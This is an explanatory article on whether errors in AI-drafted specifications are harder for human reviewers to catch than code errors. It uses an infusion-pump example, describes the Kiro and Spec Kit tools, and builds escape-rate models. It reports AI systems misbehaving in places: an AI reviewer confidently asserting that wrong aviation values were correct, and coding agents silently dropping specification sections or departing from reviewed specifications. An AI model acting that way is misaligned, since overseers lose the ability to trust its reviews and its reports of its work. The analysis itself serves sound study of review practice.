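# Human review of AI-generated specifications compared with AI-generated code

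## What specifications and test plans do in a review

Software engineers usually write a specification, a written description of what a system has to do, before or while they build the system. They later judge the code and tests against it. AI systems now draft specifications and test plans as well as code, and people review the drafts. A reviewer can check code against the specification, but may have nothing written to check the specification against. This difference matters for medical devices, aircraft and other safety-critical systems. Engineers disagree about whether it makes specification errors harder to catch than code errors, and by how much.

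### From intent to code and tests

Specifications and test plans start from intent, which is what the people responsible for a system need it to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A requirement is one written statement of something the system must do or a limit it must respect. A specification is the set of requirements, in prose or logic, against which engineers judge code and tests. A specification written in logic, so that a program can check code against it, is called a formal specification. A test plan sets out what the team will test, how, and which results count as a pass. Every test also needs a test oracle, which supplies the expected result. The oracle is usually the specification, but it can be a human expert, an older version of the program or even the code under test.

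Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a post on the company's developer blog, lists four handoffs at which teams lose meaning: from stakeholder needs to product requirements, from requirements to design, from design to implementation, and from implementation to validation and release. At every handoff after the first, a reviewer can consult the output of the previous stage, for example by reading requirement 12 to see whether the design covers it. At the first handoff, there may be nothing written to consult, because stakeholder needs may exist only in conversations, working habits, or the minds of users, such as the nurses who will use a medical device.

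Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a product matches its specification, and validation means checking that the specification or the finished product matches the intent. According to *A lightweight and configurable spec framework*, the home page of the specification management tool OpenSpec, users validate that the requirements "describe the right thing" and verify that the implementation matches them. Other writers on AI-drafted specifications use the terms more loosely. The last step in Microsoft's list is called "Validate" but consists of verifying that the output matches the spec. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, a guide for practitioners, also uses "validate" for the phase that checks whether the code meets the spec, though that phase can include acceptance testing by stakeholders, which is validation in the stricter sense.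 So a team can complete a step called validation without finding out whether its specification was right.

A specification is faithful if it allows the behaviour people intend and rules out the rest. This is hard to judge. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a post about an Amazon coding tool, says there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", meaning that nobody else knows what the user meant. That slightly overstates the problem, because some of the intent is often written down in a customer's request, the manual of an earlier model or a hazard analysis (a list of the ways a device could hurt someone), and a reviewer can compare the new specification with those. But each of these documents is also someone's attempt to put intent into words, and it may have the same gap. The contrast with code is also limited, because a reviewer can see that a program crashes without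 a specification.

### An infusion pump with a missing rule

An invented example makes this concrete. An infusion pump pushes fluid through a tube into a patient's vein, and air in the tube can harm the patient. The hospital needs the pump to stop in two situations: when a single bubble of 100 microlitres or more passes the sensor, and when smaller bubbles add up to 1,000 microlitres within 15 minutes. (The figures are for illustration only.) An engineer asks an AI system to specify a pump that stops when there is air in the line, and the draft contains two requirements on the subject:

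1. WHEN the sensor detects a bubble of 100 microlitres or more, THE PUMP SHALL stop infusing and sound an alarm.
2. WHILE no such bubble is present, THE PUMP SHALL infuse at the set rate.

The specification omits the cumulative limit. An AI system then writes code that compares each bubble with 100 microlitres, and a test plan with bubbles of 80, 100 and 150 microlitres. According to the specification, the pump should keep running for the smallest bubble and stop for the other two. Every test passes. Every requirement has a test, so a reviewer who compares the test plan with the specification finds full coverage. But if bubbles of 80 microlitres pass the sensor once a minute, the thirteenth brings the total to 1,040 microlitres and the pump is still running, as requirement 2 specifies. A programmer who knew about the danger and added a cumulative stop would be departing from the specification,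 and a strict code reviewer would have grounds to object.

If the specification has the right threshold but the code contains 1,000 instead of 100, the test with the 150-microlitre bubble fails because the pump keeps running when it should stop. Even without the test, a reviewer comparing the code with the specification would see that the numbers don't match. If the specification itself contains the wrong number, the code also uses 1,000, the test plan requires the pump to ignore a 150-microlitre bubble, and every test passes.

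This is a common-cause error, a single mistake that affects several supposedly separate checks. Code review, test-plan review and the test run for the pump all depend on the same two sentences, so they are not independent. Piskala advises teams that find a mismatch to decide whether the code or the spec is wrong, and to correct whichever it is. That advice is sensible, but it applies only when something fails, and here nothing does.

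Validation is the remaining check. The hospital might notice the problem in a trial of the finished pump. The team might catch it earlier in a requirements inspection, a structured reading of a requirements document to find defects, but only if one of the readers knows that small bubbles add up. The measure for comparing specification errors with code errors is the escape rate, the share of errors of a given kind that pass every check and reach users. The pump example shows how a specification error can escape, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

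### Kinds of specification error

A specification can go wrong in other ways besides leaving something out. Staying with the pump:

- Wrong value: the threshold for a single bubble is 1,000 microlitres, and the clinicians need 100.
- Missing case: no rule covers small bubbles that add up.
- Ambiguity: "the pump shall stop when air exceeds 100 microlitres" could refer to one bubble or to a running total.
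- Contradiction: one requirement has the pump stop at once for a large bubble, and another forbids any interruption in the first minute of a dose.
- A condition too weak to exclude bad behaviour: "the pump shall sound an alarm when it detects a large bubble" permits a pump that sounds the alarm and goes on infusing.

Kiro's own list has four classes: ambiguity, inconsistency, incompleteness and the wrong level of detail. A requirement has the wrong level of detail if it is too vague to test ("the system shall support authentication") or if it prescribes a mechanism instead of a behaviour. Wrong values are not on the list because it comes from properties that any decent specification should have, which a program can check for without knowing the intent. A requirement with 1,000 in place of 100 is wrong, but it is still testable, unambiguous, consistent with the requirements around it and free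 of implementation detail.

By Kiro's definition, a specification is complete if it prescribes some behaviour for every combination of inputs. The pump draft meets that definition because requirement 2 covers everything that requirement 1 does not. A program that searches for gaps would therefore find none, even though the hospital would consider a rule missing. Under Kiro's definition, the fault is instead a rule that permits too much.

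### How Kiro drafts a specification

Kiro is a coding environment in which an AI agent writes planning documents before code. Kiro's *Specs*, a documentation page updated in November 2026, lists three files for each new feature: requirements.md, design.md and tasks.md. The agent writes all three. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* describes what the user does at each stage.

The user first types a description of the feature. The agent uses it to generate requirements.md, which contains user stories (short statements of who wants what and why), edge cases, and acceptance criteria. The criteria are written in EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), which uses the same "WHEN ... THE SYSTEM SHALL ..." pattern as the pump requirements above. The user is then supposed to check that the requirements are complete and meet their needs, and to add any missing scenarios and edge cases.

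After that confirmation, the agent writes design.md, which covers architecture, data models, error handling and a testing strategy. The testing strategy is the closest thing in the workflow to a test plan. The user reviews the technical approach and confirms that the design is feasible. Kiro's tutorial *Using specs for complex work* says users can give detailed feedback or just type "LGTM" (looks good to me) to move on.

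The last document, tasks.md, breaks the design into tasks. The user reviews the breakdown, adjusts priorities, marks some tasks as optional and starts the implementation. According to the tutorial, the list often puts test development last. In the trial Böckeler (2025) describes in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, each task ended with the numbers of the requirements it served. This is good practice for tracing code back to its reasons, but no task will refer to a requirement that nobody wrote.

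Only the first of these approvals validates the requirements. At the design and task stages, the user takes the requirements as fixed and judges whether the plan is workable. Even for the first approval, the user has little to check the draft against. Kiro describes the user's initial prompt as the "de-facto requirement", the only tangible record of what anyone wanted. For the pump, that record is a phrase about air in the line. A reviewer who compares the draft with the phrase will find that the draft covers it, and may then show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

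Kiro also has workflows that move or remove the approvals. In the design-first variant, Kiro derives the requirements from an architecture the user has approved. This guarantees that the requirements are technically feasible, but not that they are the right ones. For example, if the approved pump design had no memory for past bubbles, Kiro would be unlikely to derive a cumulative limit from it. Kiro's *Quick Spec*, updated in August 2026, describes a mode with no approval gates between phases. The agent first asks a few questions (two to four, according to Kiro's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*), then writes all three files in one pass and delivers a task list. The user can edit the files afterwards. For high-stakes systems and compliance-sensitive domains, Kiro recommends the standard workflow with explicit review gates.

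In May 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Amazon added an optional check between the requirements and the design. It is available in the desktop editor and on the command line but not in the web and mobile versions. Kiro's account of the method has three stages:

1. A language model rewrites vague requirements into testable ones. It works backwards from the user's goal and looks for conditions that could prevent it. In Kiro's example, a feature for deleting a property listing went from five acceptance criteria to eight, with new rules for properties that have active leases, properties that do not exist and users who cancel.
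2. The model translates each requirement into formal logic several times over. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, groups the translations that mean the same thing. If nearly all fall into one group, the tool accepts that reading. If they scatter widely, the tool discards the translation and the requirement needs rewording. If they settle into a few groups, the tool shows the user a situation in which the two leading readings disagree and asks which one they meant.
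3. The solver searches the whole set for contradictions and gaps. The tool also produces examples of behaviour that the specification currently allows or forbids, for the user to confirm.

Users see all of this as questions with two suggested answers, one of which leaves the requirement unchanged. They can also let a language model choose the answer.

The solver would find no problem with the pump's requirements. Requirement 1 is worded precisely, so the translations would agree, and the two requirements do not conflict or leave a gap between them. The problem of cumulative air could still come up in two ways. The model might raise it in the first stage, when it looks for things that could go wrong, or the tool might generate a scenario in which 80-microlitre bubbles keep passing while the pump runs, and ask whether the user intends that. I would not rely on either to protect a patient, and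 the second works only if the user knows why the answer is no. Kiro's developers concede that the method needs the most work on unwritten domain knowledge, the "dark matter" of requirements.

### How GitHub Spec Kit drafts a specification

Spec Kit is an open-source toolkit from GitHub that adds a set of commands to whichever AI coding agent a team already uses. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced it with commands to specify, plan and list tasks. According to the project's introductory page, *Spec Kit*, the toolkit reached version 1.0.0 one year after the first commit and works with more than 30 agents. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* now sets out nine steps for production features.

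| Step | What the agent produces | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | A file of principles for the whole project | Supplies the principles |
| Specify | The feature specification | Describes what to build and why |
| Clarify | Questions about underspecified points | Answers them; the agent updates the specification |
| Plan | Design documents | Chooses the technology and architecture |
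| Checklist | A list of quality criteria for the requirements | Ticks each item once satisfied that the requirements meet it |
| Tasks | An ordered task list | No set task beyond general review |
| Analyze | A report of conflicts and gaps across specification, plan and tasks | Fixes problems at their source and runs it again |
| Implement | The code | Decides whether to go ahead if checklist items are still open |
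| Converge | New tasks wherever the code falls short of the documents | Repeats the last two steps until no gaps remain, then reviews the result |

For smaller features, GitHub offers a shorter path that skips the constitution, clarify, checklist and analyze steps. Those steps include most of the points at which a person has to think about the requirements.

Much depends on how the agent handles details the user did not mention. According to Mintlify, a third-party documentation site that describes a slightly earlier version of Spec Kit, the specify command can mark at most three points as needing clarification. The agent makes an informed guess about most other details, and the specification has a place for listing assumptions. This cap keeps users from facing too many questions, and it is probably fine for a photo album. For the pump, though, the cumulative limit would be marked only if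 it were among the three most important unknowns that the agent noticed. If the agent never thought of the limit, the reviewer would see neither a marker nor a listed assumption.

GitHub makes reviewers responsible for Spec Kit's custom checklists, and the implement command asks before it proceeds if any boxes are empty. Spec Kit also has a built-in requirements checklist, which the specify and clarify commands maintain. According to Mintlify, its items include "Edge cases identified". The agent that drafted the specification therefore also records on this checklist whether the draft is good, so a full set of ticks does not mean that a person has approved it.

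GitHub expects people to read all this. In a blog post quoted by Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, it tells Spec Kit users that "your role isn't just to steer. It's to verify". Böckeler tried Spec Kit and Kiro in September 2025 and found their output tedious to read. Kiro turned one small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria, and Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files that Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. This is one user's experience with early versions, and both tools have changed a good deal since then.

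The final step, converge, compares the code with the specification, the plan and the task list. For the pump, it would find a rule about single bubbles and code that implements it, and would report that the work had converged.

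## The case that specification errors are harder to catch

The missing rule about small bubbles survived every stage of the pump's development because every stage referred back to the same two requirements. People who think specification errors are harder to catch than code errors expect this to happen often. Their argument has four premises:

1. Later checks inherit the specification's errors. As with the pump, code that faithfully reproduces a mistake passes them all.
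2. Omissions leave nothing on the page to notice. A reviewer can query a number that looks wrong, but has to think of a missing rule unprompted.
3. Fluent drafts discourage doubt. An AI system writes tidy requirements whether or not it has grasped the problem, so the reviewer loses the warning that a rough draft used to give.
4. One model may write the specification, the code and the tests. If it lacks some piece of knowledge, all three are likely to have the same gap and to agree with each other.

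If the premises hold, a specification error faces fewer effective checks than a code error, and a larger share of specification errors reaches users.

### Errors that later checks inherit

Adding more checks does not necessarily help catch specification errors. *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an unusually thorough set. One gate checks the quality of the specification's text, eighteen check that the code and tests for each use case match the structure of its specification, and another applies 188 machine-checkable rules. Three language models from different vendors can also review the code against the specification, with another model resolving any differences between their reviews. The eighteen structural gates and the model review take the specification as given.

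One rule blocks certain public operations in the code if the specification does not declare them. This helps against coding agents that add features nobody requested, but it could also reject a cumulative stop that a programmer added to the pump.

Some developers rely on the specification even more heavily. In the banking case study *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), nobody inspected the code line by line as it evolved. The developers relied on specification review, a proof about one central property, formal contracts and checks on the running program. The code appeared correct the first time the AI generated it from a reviewed specification. But once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or sections.

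### Why omissions are hard to see

People are bad at noticing that important information is missing, a tendency psychologists call omission neglect. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022) studied it in shoppers choosing products, and note that some circumstances make people more alert to gaps (*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*).

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a logical reason why omissions resist review, and it applies to people as well as machines. A reviewer with a perfect adviser, who can say whether any given item belongs on a list, can find every wrong item by asking about each entry in turn. To find a missing item, the reviewer has to think of it first, which is the same work as writing the list. Without separate evidence of how long the list should be or what it should cover, the reviewer can never be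 certain that it is complete. People can still notice omissions, and a nurse who has seen small bubbles add up may think of the missing pump rule at once.

To compare how well language models catch wrong additions and omissions, Chen and colleagues gave them lists of words that fit a definition, after adding two wrong words or deleting two right ones. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the added words but only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. A larger model recovered 38% of the deleted words, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions per list when nothing was missing.

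GPT-5.1 looked better on an easier version of the task that gave it all the candidate words and a simple rule for choosing among them. It caught 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the omissions, but it proposed additions to 54% of the lists that were already complete. Its detection rate for omissions was therefore only about nine points above its false-alarm rate, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin for wrong words was 30 points.

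Medical notes are closer to specifications, since a missing fact can hurt someone. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would score a flawed note below an intact one. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight judge setups, the models succeeded 79–94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and 50–63% of the time when it was an omission.

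The evidence on human reviewers is less clear. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Fox and colleagues cite this result and suspect that trouble catching omissions is characteristic of machine judges. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to identify.

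Code can have omissions too, but its reviewer can look for them by checking the code against a correct specification. The reviewer of a specification usually has no such list to check against. Fox and colleagues got better detection from a similar arrangement, in which a model first listed the facts in the consultation and then checked the note for each of them.

Models can miss omissions even when they have the complete original to compare against. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed. On code changes, the best model scored 40% on a measure that penalizes both missed omissions and false alarms. Three of the models scored at least 86% when asked to find inserted lines instead. Current models are well ahead of these, but the result is a reason not to assume that code reviewers will catch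 every omission they could find by checking the code against the specification.

### Fluent drafts

Fluency can make errors harder to catch in code too. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners, three of whom described AI-generated work that looked correct at first glance but was hard to validate. The researchers call this "false correctness", and their examples concern code. So fluency alone does not make specification errors harder to catch than code errors. Fluency matters more for specifications because tests can expose errors in a fluent program, but nobody can run a prose requirement to check whether it matches what the hospital needs.

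### Zietsman's argument that AI review is circular

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argued that AI review of AI-generated code is circular unless the reviewer has an outside reference. Without one, the reviewer has to infer the code's purpose from the code itself. If the reviewer and the author are models from the same family, they also have similar training and are likely to share blind spots.

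The statistical part of the argument is that a second reviewer helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, together they miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same errors. Using models from different companies may reduce the share they all miss, but it gives none of them information about what the customer wanted. Zietsman therefore treats diversity and an outside reference as separate needs.

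Zietsman proposes executable specifications as the reference. These are concrete examples of required behaviour, written in a "given, when, then" form that a program can run as tests. In three small experiments, Zietsman compared them with AI reviewers that saw no specification. Each experiment used five Python functions with one planted bug each, and each reviewer examined every function five times.

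- The first experiment used textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error and a mishandled leap year. Claude found all of them every time.
- The second used code that was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude found three of the bugs in every run and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the last one, a function that interpolated interest rates linearly where the bond market's convention is log-linear.
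- The third used four reviewers: Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. None of them caught a violation of a medical coding rule in 20 attempts. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Gemini caught the swap every time and the other three never did. In all five runs, Claude asserted that the swapped values were the correct rule.

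The executable specifications caught every bug, but Zietsman acknowledges that the comparison favours them because whoever wrote the scenarios knew where the bugs were. The contrast between textbook bugs and bugs that depend on specialist rules is more useful. The missing limit in the pump is closer to the bugs that depend on specialist rules.

Zietsman's remedy depends on where the specification comes from. Zietsman argues that executable specifications are now practical partly because AI can draft them, and cites a study by Fonseca, Lima and Faria at BMW. In that study, AI generated scenarios from work tickets in under five minutes, and practitioners often reported saving a full day per feature. Zietsman leaves people responsible for confirming that the scenarios match the intent.

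Suppose a model writes the test scenario for fuel reserves and nobody who knows the aviation rule reads it. If the model has wrongly learned that jets need 45 minutes, it will probably write 45 in the scenario. A program with the same error then passes, and a correct program fails. The test gives the same result on every run, but it no longer provides the independent check on the model that was the reason for using it.

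Zietsman has a category for specifications that do not describe what users need: "If the specification is wrong, the pipeline confirms the wrong thing." For these, Zietsman suggests user testing and observing the product in use. Missing scenarios go in another category, which Zietsman expects to shrink as teams become more disciplined about writing specifications. That is plausible when someone on the team knows the missing rule. A follow-up paper, *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026), found systematic gaps in the prompts that practitioners write to govern agents, which are themselves specifications.

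### A simple model of escape rates

A small calculation shows why the number of checks matters. Let c be the share of code errors that code review catches, t the share that testing against the specification catches, and v the share that validation catches. If the checks are independent, a code error escapes only by getting past all three:

Code escape rate = (1 − c)(1 − t)(1 − v)

A specification error faces only specification review, which catches a share s, and validation:

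Specification escape rate = (1 − s)(1 − v)

With invented values of c = s = 0.6, t = 0.8 and v = 0.3, the code escape rate is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 5.6%, and the specification escape rate is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. Reviewers are equally good at both tasks in this example. Specification errors escape five times as often entirely because testing catches four in five code errors and no specification errors.

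The two rates are equal when 1 − s = (1 − c)(1 − t). With these values, s must be 0.92, so specification reviewers would have to miss only 8% of errors, while code reviewers could miss 40%. Validation does not affect this condition because it applies equally to both.

Better testing increases the ratio. If t rises to 0.95, the code escape rate falls to 1.4% and the specification escape rate stays at 28%. The product is safer, but specification errors make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

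The value of s could be lower than 0.6 if an AI system does the reviewing. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on engineering requirements, and the best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the issues experts had identified. The models almost always missed problems of correctness and necessity. Setting s to 0.47 would raise the specification escape rate to 37%, though many of the experts' issues were probably less serious than a missing safety rule. Adding a person may not solve this. In an experiment reported in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT's help made student inspectors worse at finding flawed requirements.

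### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the checks are independent, that validation catches both kinds of error equally well, and that coding and testing never expose a specification error. All three assumptions are doubtful. The table shows how the results change under other invented values.

| Change to the original example | Code errors that escape | Specification errors that escape |
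|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.6% | 28% |
| Some errors are hard for every check | 12.6% | 34% |
| Tests share the code's mistakes, so t = 0.4 | 16.8% | 28% |
| Validation catches 60% of specification errors | 5.6% | 16% |
| Coding and testing expose half of specification errors | 5.6% | 14% |

The checks are not independent even when the human reviewers are careful, because some errors are harder to find than others. For the second row, suppose that half of all errors are easy to find and half are hard. Review catches 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones. Testing catches all of the easy code errors and 60% of the hard ones. Validation catches 50% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, in both specifications and code. The average catch rates are the same as before, but hard errors are more likely to get past every check. The escape rates for specification and code errors both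 rise, and the ratio of the first to the second falls from 5 to 2.7.

AI checkers make independence less likely still. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests from the same model context may share assumptions or errors. Switching to another company's model may not help much, judging by other fields:

- On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, against 91% for the best single model.
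- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

None of these studies concerned software review, so they do not provide a value for t. They do show that having one model write everything has a mixed effect on the argument. If AI-written tests repeat the code's mistakes, more code errors escape, which narrows the gap between the two rates.

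Validation could be better at catching specification errors than code errors, because it is the check that compares the pump with what the hospital needs. For example, if the pump sounded an alarm at every harmless bubble, nurses would complain on the first day. But a short trial may never produce a long run of small bubbles, and it won't if the team takes its trial scenarios from the specification. With s at 0.6, validation would have to catch 86% of specification errors to reduce their escape rate to 5.6%.

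The assumption that coding and testing expose nothing is the easiest to refute. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, first used language models to review each task's specification and tests. It then ran coding agents on the task and examined their failures, which could reveal defects that were hard to find by reading alone. This worked partly because the tests were written before the specification and checked against an existing program. Unlike the pump's tests, they therefore contained information that the specification might lack.

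Human programmers also expose specification errors by asking awkward questions. A software architect interviewed by Stolze and Strässle said that language models do not challenge weak input the way an experienced engineer would. Spec Kit's clarifying questions only partly make up for this.

If the changes in the last three rows all happen together, 16.8% of code errors escape compared with 8% of specification errors, which reverses the order. The argument that specification errors are harder to catch therefore depends on the project. It is strongest when the tests are good at finding code errors but come entirely from the specification, and when nobody involved in coding or validation knows independently what the system should do.

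### From escape rates to risk

The expected harm from each kind of error is the number of errors multiplied by the share that escape and the average harm of an escaped error, so a higher escape rate does not by itself mean more risk. Suppose a project starts with 100 code errors and 10 specification errors. At the original escape rates, 5.6 code errors and 2.8 specification errors reach users. If both kinds are equally harmful on average, code errors are the larger source of risk, even though each specification error is five times as likely to escape.

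Accident records can help show whether specification errors and code errors differ in average harm. Specification errors may do more damage in safety-critical systems, which often have a backup in case the main computer fails. If a separate team programs the backup from the same specification, the backup may avoid the main computer's code errors but will probably reproduce the specification errors. If escaped specification errors were twice as harmful on average as escaped code errors, the two kinds would carry equal risk in this example.

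## The case for reviewing specifications before code

Advocates of spec-driven development, in which a team writes a specification and then has AI write the code from it, mostly agree that errors in the specification spread to the code. Microsoft summarizes this as "Spec quality = output quality". Advocates conclude that people should spend most of their review time on the specification, because a correction there reaches everything built from it. Critics doubt that reviewers will find the errors. Both could be right, since the most important errors to find may also be the hardest to catch.

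### Why advocates start with the specification

A specification is usually much shorter than the code it describes. Piskala gives the example of a developer who asks an AI system to "add photo sharing to my app", leaving the system to guess the file formats, size limits and permissions. A four-sentence specification settles most of these details. Under it, for example, users can upload JPEG or PNG files of up to 10 MB, and only the uploader can delete a photo. Anyone can check four sentences in a minute or two, while the code could easily run to hundreds of lines.

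People who don't program can also read a specification. A nurse who couldn't follow an infusion pump's code could still object to a rule about air bubbles in its specification. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found some signs of this when they interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec-driven tools. In the few organisations where specifications passed between developers and other staff, interviewees reported better shared understanding, while teams made up only of developers gained less.

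Correcting an error in the specification also prevents it from being built. In the escape-rate model, with its original invented values, a code error that code review misses has a 14% chance of reaching users, because testing and validation may still catch it. The chance is 70% for a specification error that specification review misses. Finding one specification error therefore prevents as many escapes as finding five code errors. If the errors are equally harmful, reviewers should start with the specification unless they find code errors more than five times as fast as specification errors.

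AI now writes more code than people can read. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), the average pull request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) takes the argument furthest, proposing that specification review replace code review as the main quality check. It treats code as disposable, to be regenerated whenever the specification changes. Carmakers already do something similar. According to Piskala, their engineers build control algorithms in Simulink, a modelling tool, test them by simulation, and generate certified C code that nobody edits by hand. But these engineers can run the model before they generate code, which nobody can do with a prose specification. They also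 trust their code generator, whereas Böckeler got different code from the same specification on repeated attempts with Tessl, a tool that generates code files from specifications.

### A review of 67 sources and a four-month pilot

Farrag's paper is the most ambitious attempt to support the case with evidence. Farrag selected 67 of 312 candidate sources: 29 peer-reviewed studies, 18 preprints, 12 industry reports and 8 less formal sources such as blog posts. Farrag wanted to explain why AI tools speed up individual programmers in many experiments while the software their organisations deliver often becomes less reliable, and concluded that the limiting factor is "specification discipline, not model capability".

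The sources are better evidence for the puzzle than for the explanation that poor specifications cause it. Most of the studies in Farrag's tables measure what happens when programmers use AI, and few compare teams that write specifications with teams that don't. In one trial, 16 experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools. Poor specifications might explain that, but so might the time it takes to check AI output in a large, familiar codebase. A single research team also selected and classified all the sources, with no independent check.

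The pilot provides more direct evidence. It involved 14 engineers working on three web projects at one company. All of them had at least three years' experience and already used AI assistants. They worked as usual for two months, from tickets and informal diagrams, and then used Spec Kit for the next two. Each project's team wrote a constitution and had to take medium- and high-impact changes through the specify, plan and tasks steps.

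| Measure | Before Spec Kit | With Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to deliver a feature | 8–12 working days | 6–9 working days |
| Late hotfixes (urgent repairs) per sprint | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| Rollbacks (withdrawn releases) per month | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Changed lines reverted within two weeks | 12–18% | 6–10% |
| Engineers' confidence, out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Time spent writing specification and plan | Not applicable | 45–90 minutes per medium feature |

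These numbers are encouraging, but the pilot had no control group, and Farrag accepts that better AI models or a lighter workload could explain the change. The figures are approximate, and some counts are small. The rollback rates represent between four and eight rollbacks in the first two months and at most two in the second two months.

Spec Kit also introduced several practices at once, including written principles, testing requirements, planning and smaller tasks, any of which could have reduced the hotfixes. Farrag does not report how many errors the engineers found by reading specifications and how many by reading code. A rule that everyone overlooked would appear in the figures only if it caused trouble within two months. The pilot is good evidence that experienced web developers can work this way without slowing down, but weak evidence that it makes their software more reliable. It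 provides almost no evidence about whether a medical device company should move reviewers from code to specifications.

### Reviewing code with and without a specification

*When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (InfoQ, 2026) reports an experiment in which five developers each reviewed two AI-generated banking services. For one service they had an approved specification and design documents with 20 numbered rules, including one that money must never appear or vanish in a transfer, while for the other they had only the public interface. They found 52.5% of the deviations from the rules with the specification and 51.8% without it. The reviews took 48 minutes with the specification and 27 without, so reviewers found about seven deviations an hour with it and twelve without.

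The specification made the findings easier to defend. Reviewers who had it tied 81% of their findings to a particular rule, while those without it often couldn't tell whether the behaviour they saw was intended. Ninety reviews by language models showed the same pattern. With a specification, the models found no more deviations but tied far more of them to a rule.

This result is awkward for both sides, because advocates would expect a good specification to help reviewers find more errors, and so would anyone who thinks code errors are easier to catch because reviewers can compare the code with something. The choice of banking may partly explain the result, since any developer can guess without a specification that money shouldn't vanish, but few could guess how much air a pump may let through in 15 minutes. Five reviewers are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Nobody in the experiment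 reviewed the specification itself, which is what advocates most want people to do.

The same researcher tested whether specifications improve the code that AI writes. On simple tasks, models scored 59% when they wrote code directly and 92% when they wrote a specification first. But they scored 95% when they only thought through the edge cases first, so most of the gain came from thinking ahead. On a harder banking task, working with a specification raised a weaker model's score by about 21 points and a strong model's by about two. If this holds more widely, better models will depend less on specifications to write good code, though people will still need a way to say what they want.

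Most of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found agents more reliable with a specification, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period.

Specification review looks most promising when the reviewers know something the author doesn't. Piskala describes a financial company whose services kept failing when deployed together, because each team had made different assumptions about how they would connect. The company then required a written interface specification before any coding, and the teams that would use each service reviewed it. Integration time fell by 75%. This is a case study without a controlled comparison, but the review plausibly helped because the reviewers knew what data their own programs needed and could check the specification against those needs.

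### Long drafts and disobedient agents

The argument from scarce attention depends on specifications being short and worth reading. Böckeler's trial of Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl raised doubts about both. One user story that Kiro generated for a small bug asked for a function to "handle edge cases gracefully", which gives a reviewer nothing to check. Böckeler also tried Spec Kit on a medium-sized feature but never finished building it. Böckeler estimated that running the tool and reviewing its files took about as long as writing the whole feature with ordinary AI assistance would have.

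Many users respond by skimming. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or left the review to other AI agents. Those who read every specification in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed them together. In the public projects the researchers studied, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications, though people may have discussed them elsewhere. Some skimming is sensible, since acceptance criteria deserve more attention than background written for the agent. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a team that leaves the review to an agent loses the one step at which a person decides what the system should do.

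The people in charge may have contributed little to the specification. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification. The median prompt was 120 words long, and one was just "you can write the spec". The projects' specifications still looked respectable, and 86% listed acceptance criteria. However, students saved 14% of the specifications in the same step as the code they described, which suggests that nobody reviewed those before coding began.

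Agents also depart from specifications that people have reviewed. When Böckeler used Spec Kit to extend an existing program, the agent correctly described the program's existing classes in its research notes. It later mistook those notes for a new specification and generated duplicates of the classes. Developers were still telling Agarwal and colleagues about similar behaviour in mid-2026. If a specification sets login sessions to expire after 30 minutes and the agent writes 60, even a perfect review of the specification will not catch the error. Tests probably would catch an error in a simple number like this, as advocates can reply, but the team then still has to check the code, by testing if not by reading.

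### Whether a complete specification is harder to write than the program

Livshits makes a more basic objection in *The Specification Spectrum*. Proving that a program is entirely correct first requires a complete formal specification, and writing one for a messy real-world application is often harder and takes longer than writing the program. People who program by hand work out what they want as they go. If they have to specify it all first, they need the same precision earlier and in a less familiar language.

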